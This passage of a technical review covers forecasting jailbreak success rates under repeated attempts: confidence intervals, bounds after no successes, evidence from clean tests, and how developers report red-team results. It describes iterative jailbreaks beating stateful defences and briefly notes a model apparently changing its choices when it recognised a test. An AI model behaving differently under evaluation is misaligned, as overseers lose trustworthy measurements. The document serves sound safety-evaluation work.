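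Defenders can also look for similar queries across all accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reviews this approach for image classifiers, where a run of similar but harmless images, such as stills from a security camera, can cause a false alarm. For language models, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that judging similar queries as a group cut the success rates of two unchanged attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. Attackers who adapted to the defence regained success rates of up to 100%.

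Most of the data behind the forecasts come from runs that no defender interrupted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions, which would have cut runs short and biased the results. A curve measured on an open model, or through an account exempt from bans, can overestimate what the same attack would achieve against a service that enforces them. The size of the overestimate depends on d and on how many accounts the attacker can get, and a record of attempts and verdicts contains neither.

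## Putting intervals around a projection

An interval around a projected success rate shows how far off the projection may be. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions, provided its assumptions hold. Attack forecasts have four main sources of error. The first is chance in which attempts succeed. The second is the choice of test requests, since a different set could have given a different result. Both contribute to the third, which is error in the fitted parameters, such as the exponent α. The fourth is the assumed shape of the difficulty distribution, which may be wrong, and more data of the same kind may not reveal the mistake.

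### Attempts and requests

For the measured rate, ASR@n, we can separate the first two sources exactly. Write F(N) for the average failure rate at N attempts. A request with per-attempt success probability p resists n attempts with probability q = (1 − p)^n. The variance of such a yes-or-no outcome is q − q², and q² = (1 − p)^(2n) is the chance of resisting twice as many attempts. With m requests, the variance of the measured ASR@n is therefore

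[F(n) − F(2n)] / m, if the evaluator repeats the attempts at the same requests,

F(n)[1 − F(n)] / m, if the evaluator also draws new requests.

In the earlier SABER example, ASR@100 was 60% and α was 0.4, so F(100) is 40% and F(200) is about 30%. With 159 requests, the measured 60% has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points from chance in the attempts alone. Drawing new requests as well raises it to 3.9 points. Variances add, so the choice of requests alone contributes 3.0 points, which more attempts at the same 159 requests cannot reduce.

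An evaluator who only wants to know about these 159 requests can use the figure of 2.5 points. For harmful requests in general, the figure is at least 3.9 points, and even that assumes the test set resembles a random sample of such requests.

In five of six comparisons in Biroli's test, forecasts had larger errors on requests left out of the fit than on the requests used in it. For the larger Qwen model with the strict judge, the error in log10 of the failure rate was 0.065 on the left-out requests and 0.029 on the fitted ones. SABER's average error also rose as the test set shrank. Its target was the success rate on the full set of 159 requests, so the 1.7-point error when all 159 were used includes no error from the choice of requests. The error for harmful requests in general would be larger.

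It is tempting to treat 100 attempts at each of 159 requests as 15,900 independent attempts. The usual correction, which Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, divides the count by the design effect,

1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same group. Under a beta distribution of difficulty, ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the design effect is about 19, so the 15,900 attempts tell us as much about ASR@1 as 820 attempts at 820 different requests. The standard error of ASR@1 is 1.0 points instead of 0.2. The same correction applies to requests that are rewordings of one another. With families of 25 rewordings and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

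### What each method covers

Hughes and colleagues computed their error bars by resampling attempts while keeping the same requests. The error bars therefore capture at most the random variation in the attempts, not the uncertainty from the choice of requests.

Feng and colleagues' results show that the spread between repeated forecasts can leave out much of the error. They reported the standard deviation of each forecast of ASR@1,000 over five random draws of attempts. In six of the twelve combinations, the average forecast missed the true rate by more than two of these standard deviations. The true rate came from the same 159 requests, so the choice of requests cannot explain the misses. Most of the error must come from the beta shape or from the way the method uses it.

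Resampling requests is the better default. The evaluator draws 159 requests at random, with replacement, from the 159 tested, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each request keeps its whole record of attempts. The evaluator then refits the model, computes the forecast, and repeats the process at least a few hundred times. The interval is the middle 95% of the forecasts. It accounts for the choice of requests, the resulting error in the parameters, and the chance variation in attempts that is already in each request's record.

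If some requests are versions of one another, the evaluator has to resample each group of versions together. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on safety training in many languages, does this with 2,000 resamples. Its intervals are about 1.5 to 4 points wide for averages over many languages, but much wider for English-only results, which come from at most 200 source prompts.

Biroli resampled requests 200 times to get standard deviations for the log-normal model's parameters. For the larger Qwen model, the mean difficulty μ was 4.40 (standard deviation 0.10) with the lenient judge and 6.74 (standard deviation 0.12) when both judges had to agree on a success. The difference is about 20 times either standard deviation. Resampling requests cannot capture uncertainty about the verdicts, because every resample uses the same ones.

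The delta method needs no resampling. It takes the standard error of a parameter and multiplies it by the slope of the forecast with respect to that parameter. For SABER's anchored forecast, this gives

standard error of ASR@N ≈ (1 − forecast) × log(N/n) × standard error of α.

Feng and colleagues derive the standard errors of α and β from the curvature of the likelihood. The more sharply the likelihood peaks, the narrower the range of values that fit the counts well, and the smaller the standard errors. Both standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of requests, so halving them takes four times as many requests. Adding attempts per request helps less. With α = 0.4, β = 4 and 159 requests, the standard error of α is about 0.048 at 100 attempts per request, and unlimited attempts would only lower it to about 0.036. Their simulations show that the formula is inaccurate for small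 test sets.

A full Bayesian fit updates a prior distribution for α and β with the counts. The evaluator draws many pairs of values from the resulting posterior distribution, simulates new requests and attempts for each pair, and reports the middle 95% of the simulated success rates. This interval can reflect random variation in a future attack as well as uncertainty about α and β. Even if the true rate is exactly 84%, an attacker who targets 20 requests will usually succeed on between 14 and 20 of them. When the data contain few successes, the interval depends heavily on the prior.

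| Method | Chance in attempts | Choice of requests | Fitted parameters | Assumed shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling attempts | Yes | No | Only the error due to attempts | No |
| Resampling requests, with a refit each time | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delta method, using α and β | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SABER's anchored interval | Only through α | Only through α | α only | No |
| Full Bayesian fit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the fit includes several shapes |

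### SABER's interval, worked through

For the anchored forecast, Feng and colleagues use something simpler than the delta method. They compute a 95% interval for α, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and put both ends into the forecasting formula:

1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^(α ± 1.96 × standard error of α).

The limits stay below 100%, which the delta method does not guarantee. With α = 0.4 and a standard error of 0.05, the interval for α runs from 0.302 to 0.498. Starting from ASR@100 = 60%, it gives these results:

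| Attempts | Forecast ASR | 95% interval | Width | Highest failure rate divided by lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 60% | 60% to 60% | 0 points | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 80% to 87% | 7 points | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 94% | 90% to 96% | 6 points | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 97% | 95% to 99% | 4 points | 3.9 |

The interval is narrower at 100,000 attempts than at 1,000, even though the extrapolation is a hundred times longer, because every forecast with a positive α approaches 100% and the limits therefore end up close together. The last column shows the uncertainty growing as expected. The number of attempts an attacker needs for 95% success is also very uncertain, and could be anywhere from about 6,500 to 98,000 per request.

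The interval in the first row has zero width because it treats the measured 60% as exact. If the forecast is also meant for requests outside the test set, the 60% has a standard error of 3.9 points. This error is correlated with the error in α, because a test set with unusually many hard requests lowers both ASR@100 and α. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the model implies a correlation above 0.8. At 1,000 attempts, including the error would widen the table's interval from 80–87% to 79–88% if the two errors were independent, and to 76–90% if they were perfectly correlated. Since the correlation is high, the correct interval is close to twice as wide as the one in the table.

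Even the wider interval assumes that difficulty follows a beta distribution. An interval can miss the actual rate when the forecast goes wrong for a reason the interval doesn't account for, as with SABER's largest error, for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini. The fitted parameters give a standard error of about 0.036 for α and an interval of roughly 80% to 85% at 1,000 attempts, but the actual rate was 88.6%.

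This kind of interval is therefore narrowest at very large budgets, where the evaluator knows least about the hard requests that determine the outcome.

### When no attempt succeeds

If no attempt at any request succeeds, these methods fail. Resampling a record with no successes only produces more records like it. The beta-binomial likelihood is highest as α approaches zero, where the forecast is 0% at every budget. The logarithm in the line fit is undefined.

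An upper limit still exists. Suppose n independent attempts at one request all fail. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur applies it to a test set of 520 prompts and gets an upper limit of 0.57%. This limit does not prove that a model is safe, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of producing no harmful response to 520 prompts.

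The limit on p also gives a limit on success at any budget. With 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), the chance of at least one success in N new attempts is at most

1 − 0.05^(N/n).

| New attempts after n failures | 95% upper limit on success |
| --- | --- |
| n/100 | 3% |
| n/10 | 26% |
| n/2 | 78% |
| n | 95% |
| 2n | over 99% |

After 1,000 failures, the upper limit on an attacker's chance of success is 26% with another 100 attempts and 95% with another 1,000. The failures cannot rule out a per-attempt success probability high enough to give the attacker that 95% chance, but they do not show that the attacker will probably succeed. To lower the limit to 5% for an attacker with 1,000 attempts, the evaluator would need about 58,000 failures at that one request.

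A whole test set without successes gives a stronger limit on the average. With n attempts at each of m requests and no successes, the upper limit on ASR@N for N of at least n is

1 − 0.05^(N/(nm)).

For a given ASR@n, the average success rate at a larger budget is highest when all requests are equally hard, because there are then no very hard requests to lower the average. The formula assumes this worst case, so it holds for any distribution of difficulty, provided that attempts are independent and requests are drawn at random from the population of interest.

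With 100 failed attempts at each of 159 requests, the upper limit is 1.9% for ASR@100, 17% for ASR@1,000 and 85% for ASR@10,000. The limit stays at 1.9% for budgets below 100, even for a single attempt, because if 1.9% of all requests succeeded every time, a random set of 159 would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. These limits apply to the average across requests. For any one of the 159, the evaluator has only 100 failures, so the upper limit on the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1,000 attempts is practically 100%.

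These limits hold only if trials are counted correctly. Kaur points out that when an attacker adapts each prompt to earlier replies, the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. After five independent campaigns without a success, the upper limit on the chance that the next one succeeds is 45%.

For Claude 2, now an old model, Anthropic reported four failures among 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that fail. Each prompt had five responses, but the report did not give the number of harmful ones. As Kaur notes, this means we can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

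### Checking the shape

The first check is whether the fitted distribution could have produced the observed counts. Feng and colleagues simulated new counts from each fitted beta distribution, compared them with the real ones, and also ran a chi-squared test. Nine of the twelve combinations passed at the 5% level. The average forecast error was 1.2 points for those nine and 2.9 points for the other three, so the check seems somewhat informative, though three failures are a small sample. Passing doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, since one combination that passed had the second-largest error, 3.2 points.

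A more direct check is a backtest, in which the evaluator forecasts a budget that has already been measured:

1. Make 1,000 attempts at every request, but fit the model only to the first 100.
2. Take the requests that are still unbroken after 100 attempts, and forecast what share of them will succeed by 1,000.
3. Compare the forecast with what happened.

The second step leaves out the requests that succeeded in the first 100 attempts. They count as successes in both ASR@100 and ASR@1,000, so including them would make an anchored forecast look more accurate than it is. Using the attempts in their original order can also help the evaluator notice if p changed during the run.

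A single backtest is a weak test. In the SABER example, about 64 of the 159 requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, and the forecast is that 60% of these will be broken by 1,000. With only 64 requests, chance can move that share by up to 12 points either way, so a backtest could not reliably rule out any exponent between about 0.29 and 0.56, even though exponents in that range imply very different budgets for 95% success. Repeating the backtest across several attacks and models is more informative. SABER's tendency to forecast too low is visible only because nine of the twelve combinations erred in that direction.

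A good backtest result applies only to the range of request difficulty that the backtest reached, and growth beyond 1,000 attempts depends on harder requests.

An interval can be based on the errors of past forecasts. When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, a range from a tenth of the forecast to ten times it would have contained the true value in 86% of the tests. Such a range includes error from the assumed shape of the tail, which a formula based on the fitted model leaves out, but it applies only to similar models, queries and extrapolation distances. Jones and colleagues suggest checking the tail's shape directly by testing which type of extreme-value distribution fits each data set.

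The third check is to fit several kinds of curve and see how much they differ. The three curves below all pass through about 22% at 10 attempts and 60% at 100. One uses a beta distribution with α = 0.4, another uses a log-normal distribution, and the last assumes that 20% of requests can never succeed and that the rest follow a beta distribution.

| Attempts | Beta | Log-normal | Beta, with 20% that never succeed |
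| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 91% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 99% | 79% |

For 159 requests, the three curves predict that about 23, 28 and 20 will succeed exactly once in 100 attempts. Each number can vary by four or five by chance, so this count isn't enough to tell which curve is right. The full set of counts contains more information, and an evaluator should drop any curve that clearly doesn't fit them.

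The range across the remaining curves, called the envelope, is 76–91% at 1,000 attempts and 79–99% at 10,000, compared with SABER's 80–87% and 90–96%. The envelope widens as the projection extends further, as an uncertainty range should. To include parameter error as well, the evaluator can compute an interval for each curve by resampling requests, then report the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit.

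The envelope has no fixed probability of containing the true value. It depends on which curves the evaluator included, and adding another can widen it but not narrow it. Singh and Singh's ranges, which allow every distribution compatible with the counts, show how wide it could become.

The error also depends on how the curve is fitted. Biroli fitted the log-normal model a second way, estimating each request's difficulty separately, which meant dropping requests with fewer than three successes. The average error in log10 of the failure rate was between 0.06 and 0.22, compared with 0.02 to 0.09 when the fit included every request. An evaluator who compares curve families should therefore fit all of them to the same requests, including those on which no attempt succeeded.

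### How far beyond the data the forecasts have been tested

An interval is more believable if someone has tested the method on a similarly long extrapolation. The table lists the longest extrapolation tested on real data for each main method, along with SABER's standard test.

| Forecast | Data used | Budget tested | Distance | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line fit, Hughes and colleagues | 1,000 attempts per request | 10,000 attempts | 10-fold | 4.4 points |
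| SABER, Feng and colleagues | 100 attempts per request | 1,000 attempts | 10-fold | 1.7 points |
| SABER, Feng and colleagues | 50 attempts per request | 1,000 attempts | 20-fold | 2.3 points |
| Log-normal, Biroli | 100 altered prompts per request, 300 responses to each | 10,000 altered prompts, one response to each | 100-fold | 4% to 23% of the failure rate |
| Beta-binomial, Kazdan and colleagues | 1 to 100 attempts per problem on average | 1,000 attempts | Up to 1,000-fold | Varies by model and budget |
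| Riskiest query, Jones and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 queries | 90,000 queries | Up to 900-fold | A factor of about 50 |

The studies' extrapolation distances are not directly comparable. Biroli's hundredfold extrapolation used 30,000 responses per request. At the far end of the range they tested, Kazdan and colleagues had about one attempt per problem, so the forecast came almost entirely from the assumed beta distribution. They computed 95% intervals around their forecasts by resampling, but they took the true rates from the same problems, so their measured errors do not include the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over queries rather than attempts. They also simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries to forecast the aggregate risk, but they reused queries from a pool of 100,000.

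The tests over repeated attempts all stop at 10,000 or earlier, because checking a forecast requires measuring the true rate. With 10,000 samples per problem, Kazdan and colleagues report that they could not measure success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000. The difficulty of a forecast also depends on more than the ratio between the two budgets. Going from 10,000 attempts to a million is a hundredfold extrapolation, and Biroli's model has had small errors when extrapolating by that factor. But the outcome would depend on requests with p between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and none of these tests measured how many such requests there are.

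## Using and reporting projections in safety decisions

A developer deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator reviewing that decision, needs to know which claims a test result supports. The simplest result to analyse is a clean test, in which every attempt fails. As the last section showed, a clean test puts an upper limit on the success rate. Kaur asks how much it should also shift someone's belief that the model is safe.

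### What a clean test can prove

Kaur compares two hypotheses about the harm rate, which is the chance that one trial produces a harmful response. Under the first, the rate is an unacceptable p_u. Under the second, it is an acceptable r·p_u, where r is between 0 and 1. The likelihood ratio of a clean test is the probability of n failures in a row under the first hypothesis, divided by their probability under the second:

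Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − r·p_u)]^n.

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unacceptable by Λ gives the odds after the test. If Λ is close to 1, the test has hardly changed them.

Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, which means the acceptable model fails half as often as the unacceptable one. If the unacceptable model's harm rate is 1%, 458 clean trials bring Λ down to 0.1, which lowers a 50% probability that the model is unacceptable to 9%. If the harm rate is 0.1%, 520 clean trials give Λ = 0.77, which lowers the same probability only to 44%, because both models would probably pass. The unacceptable model has a 59% chance of passing, as given in the last section, and the acceptable one has a 77% chance.

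Setting a target τ for the likelihood ratio and solving for n gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − r·p_u)], which is about −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)].

| Unacceptable harm rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | Clean trials to cut the odds tenfold | Clean trials to cut the odds a hundredfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
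| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The same formula gives the lowest harm rate that a test of at most N_max trials can address, which is about −ln τ / [N_max(1 − r)]. For 100,000 trials, that is 1.4 in 100,000 if halving the odds is enough and 4.6 in 100,000 if the odds must fall tenfold. Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms rarer than this and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not identify which harms, if any, are that rare.

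These numbers depend on the limit of 100,000 trials and the choice of r. The limit is an assumption about cost, and the lowest rate falls in proportion as testing gets cheaper. As for r, if the alternative is a model that never fails, 230 clean trials cut the odds of a 1% harm rate tenfold, but 520 clean trials cut the odds of a 0.1% harm rate by a factor of only 1.7.

Kaur also finds that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 is stronger evidence than a run with one failure. Both results favour the safer model. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five failures, so a single failure is fewer than expected and cuts the odds about sevenfold, while a clean run cuts them 14-fold. At 0.1%, one failure counts against the model and shifts the odds more than a clean run would.

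### When p varies across requests

The formula assumes that trials are approximately independent, and Kaur warns that prompts written from shared templates are not. If every trial uses a new request drawn at random, only the average p matters, as with the aggregate risk. The formula is then exact with that average as the harm rate, even if p varies across requests.

The formula does not hold when an evaluator makes several attempts at each request. The table compares average values of p of 1% and 0.5%, assuming beta distributions with α = 0.4. In every row, all 500 of the evaluator's attempts fail.

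| Requests | Attempts at each | Factor by which the odds fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1 | 12 |
| 50 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.5 |

Five requests could all be hard ones by chance, even if the model is very vulnerable on average. In the last row, counting the 500 attempts as independent would overstate the evidence by a factor of about five.

Even 500 separate requests provide evidence only about single attempts. Under the same two distributions, ASR@1,000 is 73% for the unacceptable model and 65% for the acceptable one. A test can therefore shift the odds twelvefold towards a model being "acceptable" even though a persistent attacker would still break it on most requests. Kaur's argument still holds when p varies, but only for average risk per attempt. A developer worried about repeated attempts has to define "acceptable" by ASR at the attacker's budget.

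### Campaigns and test awareness

An adaptive attack can provide more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the chances that a whole campaign succeeds against an unacceptable model and against an acceptable one. If these chances are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the chances are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns cut the odds less than eightfold, so an attack that breaks nearly every model is poor at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones. To estimate the chance of success against an unacceptable model, an evaluator needs to run the same attack on a model known to be unsafe, as a positive control.

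The control can mislead if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, a judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made. The audit covered general conduct rather than resistance to attacks, and cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed behaviour. If awareness makes models more cautious, a clean test is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

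### Unequal costs of error

A forecast of attack success that is too low can give a developer a false sense of security, as Jones and colleagues warn, and lead to a release with too few safeguards. If the forecast is too high, the developer delays a useful product or blocks harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company kept a wider safety margin in its cybersecurity filters because the model was more capable at hacking than its predecessors, knowing that the filters would also block some legitimate work.

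Kaur turns the difference in cost into a rule. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. The developer should release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. If the odds before testing are O₀, a clean test has to reach

τ = 1 / (L·O₀).

If L = 100 and the starting odds are even, τ is 0.01. The last column of the sample-size table then applies, so at a harm rate of 0.1% the developer needs 9,204 clean trials.

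The same rule applies to a projection. Odds of 1/L are a probability of 1/(1 + L), so the developer should release only if the chance that the true ASR exceeds the acceptable level is at most 1/(1 + L). If the two errors are equally bad, L = 1 and the chance may be as high as 50%, so the median forecast must be at or below the acceptable level. If a missed failure is 39 times as bad as the other error, L = 39 and the chance may be at most 2.5%, so the upper end of a 95% interval must be at or below that level.

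A developer should also set the acceptable level of attack success before seeing the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in a review of the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 system card titled *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that readers could not tell what biology score would have triggered the next safety threshold. The developer should set the attacker's budget in advance too, because under most curves the upper limit on attack success approaches 100% as the budget grows, and a rule with no stated budget would forbid every release.

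### A decision worked through

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a model as it is or add a stricter filter that will also block some harmless requests. The service bans an account after about 100 failed attempts, and the developer expects a determined attacker to obtain up to 20 accounts, which gives a budget of 2,000 attempts per request. The developer sets L at 39 and will release the model without the filter only if ASR@2,000 is at most 25%.

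Evaluators make 200 attempts at each of 400 requests and break 40 of them, so ASR@200 is 10%. From the same counts, ASR@20 is about 3%. Three kinds of curve pass close to both values:

| Curve | Forecast ASR@2,000 | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta | 18% | 13% to 24% |
| Log-normal | 24% | 18% to 32% |
| Beta, with 80% of requests that never succeed | 15% | 11% to 20% |

By the developer's own rule, the model needs the filter or more testing, because the upper limit of the log-normal curve is 32%, above the 25% threshold. The three curves predict 14, 18 and 12 requests with exactly one success, and the evaluators found 15, so the counts give no reason to reject the log-normal curve. A developer would release the model after looking only at the three central forecasts, which are all below 25%, or after fitting only the beta distribution and using its upper limit.

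More testing could settle whether the developer can release without the filter. Continuing to 1,000 attempts on each of the 360 unbroken requests would take at most 288,000 further attempts. The beta curve predicts about 23 more breaks, the log-normal curve 37 and the curve with a ceiling 16. With 23 more breaks, ASR@1,000 would be 16%, the forecasts for 2,000 attempts would lie close together, and the highest upper limit would be about 23%, so the developer could release without the filter. With 37 more breaks, the upper limit would stay above 25%.

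### How developers report attempts now

Current documents rarely contain enough information for a calculation like this. The Fable 5.1 card, one of the more detailed, gives results on a prompt-injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model tested from another developer, succeeded 9.2% of the time with 15 attempts. The card gives no results or projections for this benchmark beyond 15 attempts.

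Anthropic also gives the raw counts, and they are little data to project from. The three percentages for Fable 5.1 are based on five successful attacks in 7,124 test runs. If the runs were spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, each scenario had about 193 runs. The table assumes that the scenarios without a success can never be broken, and compares two ways the five successes might have been distributed.

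| Attempts | Four successes in one scenario, one in another | One success in each of five scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 13.4% |

Both projections are close to the reported 1.0% at 15 attempts, but they differ by a factor of 2.5 at 1,000 attempts. Both are probably too low, since more attempts might succeed in some of the other scenarios. Publishing the number of successes in each scenario would let readers tell these cases apart.

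The test set can matter more than the number of attempts. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported its attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% at 15 attempts. The Fable 5.1 card lists 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. The newer version of the benchmark added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the newer test also let an older model answer some blocked requests. An interval computed from either set of results would not have accounted for such changes.

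The Decoder reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, Kaur's formula can be used to calculate how much this result lowers the odds that the model is unacceptable. The odds fall by a factor of about 28 if an unacceptable model would fail in 5% of scenarios and an acceptable one in 2.5%, but by a factor of less than two if those rates are 1% and 0.5%.

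Outsiders can also test forecasting methods when results are reported at several budgets. The Decoder gave rates for Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and the rate at 100 was 63%. A straight line in log(−log ASR) through the first two rates predicts 68% at 100 attempts, and a beta curve through them predicts 85%. When the two methods are fitted to the rates at 10 and 100 attempts instead, they predict 82% and 81% at 1,000. This agreement is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because the same methods differed by 17 percentage points at 100 attempts.

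Other documents report less. Like the single GPT-5.5 score mentioned earlier, OpenAI's older system card for GPT-5.2 does not show how success changes with repeated attempts, according to VentureBeat. Ulurmak and Kurban surveyed 373 studies and found no single broad safety protocol that developers applied consistently to the leading models. Developers choose their own attempt budgets and judges, and Ulurmak and Kurban call for budgets to be fixed in advance. Kaur examined nine public disclosures from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.

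Safety frameworks could set a budget for the number of attempts, but Anthropic's scheme for rating jailbreaks does not. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. One of the company's internal tests limits each run to 400 calls to the model, but that limit is not a standard for what counts as safe.

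All the published rates in these examples were measured rather than projected to larger budgets. This avoids extrapolation errors, but it leaves readers to guess what an attacker with more attempts could do.

### A filled-in report

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators state their definition of success, the limit on responses and the stopping rule, and publish a curve of success against budget. They also suggest sending the unaltered requests the same number of times, to separate the effect of the attack from that of extra attempts. Kaur's reporting template adds the unit that counts as one trial, exact counts and the positive control. The report below applies this advice to the invented decision above.

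| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Standard, fixed before testing | ASR@2,000 of at most 25%, judged by the upper end of a 95% interval |
| Threat | One person sending randomly altered versions of a harmful request |
| Attacker budget | 2,000 attempts per request: 20 accounts with about 100 attempts each |
| System | Release version, with its usual filters and randomness settings |
| Requests | 400, drawn at random from a private pool of 3,000 |
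| One attempt | One newly altered prompt and one response, with no use of earlier replies |
| Stopping rule | None: 200 attempts at every request |
| Judge | Automated, with a human check of every flagged response. It caught 45 of 50 known harmful responses. Correcting for the misses adds less than one point to each forecast |
| Raw counts | 80,000 attempts. 360 requests with no success, 15 with one, 7 with two and 18 with three or more |
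| Unaltered requests | 9 of 400 broken in 200 attempts each |
| Positive control | The same attack broke 392 of 400 requests on a version without safety training |
| Measured range | 1 to 200 attempts. ASR@20 is 3% and ASR@200 is 10% |
| Curves tried | Beta (18%), log-normal (24%), beta with 80% of requests that never succeed (15%) |
| Interval | 11% to 32%: lowest and highest limits across the curves, from resampling requests |
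| Distance extrapolated | Tenfold. Most published tests at this distance began from higher success rates |
| Not covered | Other attacks, attackers who learn from replies, and later changes to the model or filters |
| Decision | Add the filter, or continue testing to 1,000 attempts |
| Result that would overturn the forecast | Fewer than 6 or more than 56 of the 360 unbroken requests broken by attempt 1,000 |

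The last entry gives the range of counts that the three curves allow, including chance and error in their parameters. A count outside that range would mean that all three curves had the wrong shape, and the developer would have to discard the interval. A count of 50 would be within the range but would still rule out release without the filter, because ASR@1,000 would already be 22.5%, with an upper limit above 25%.
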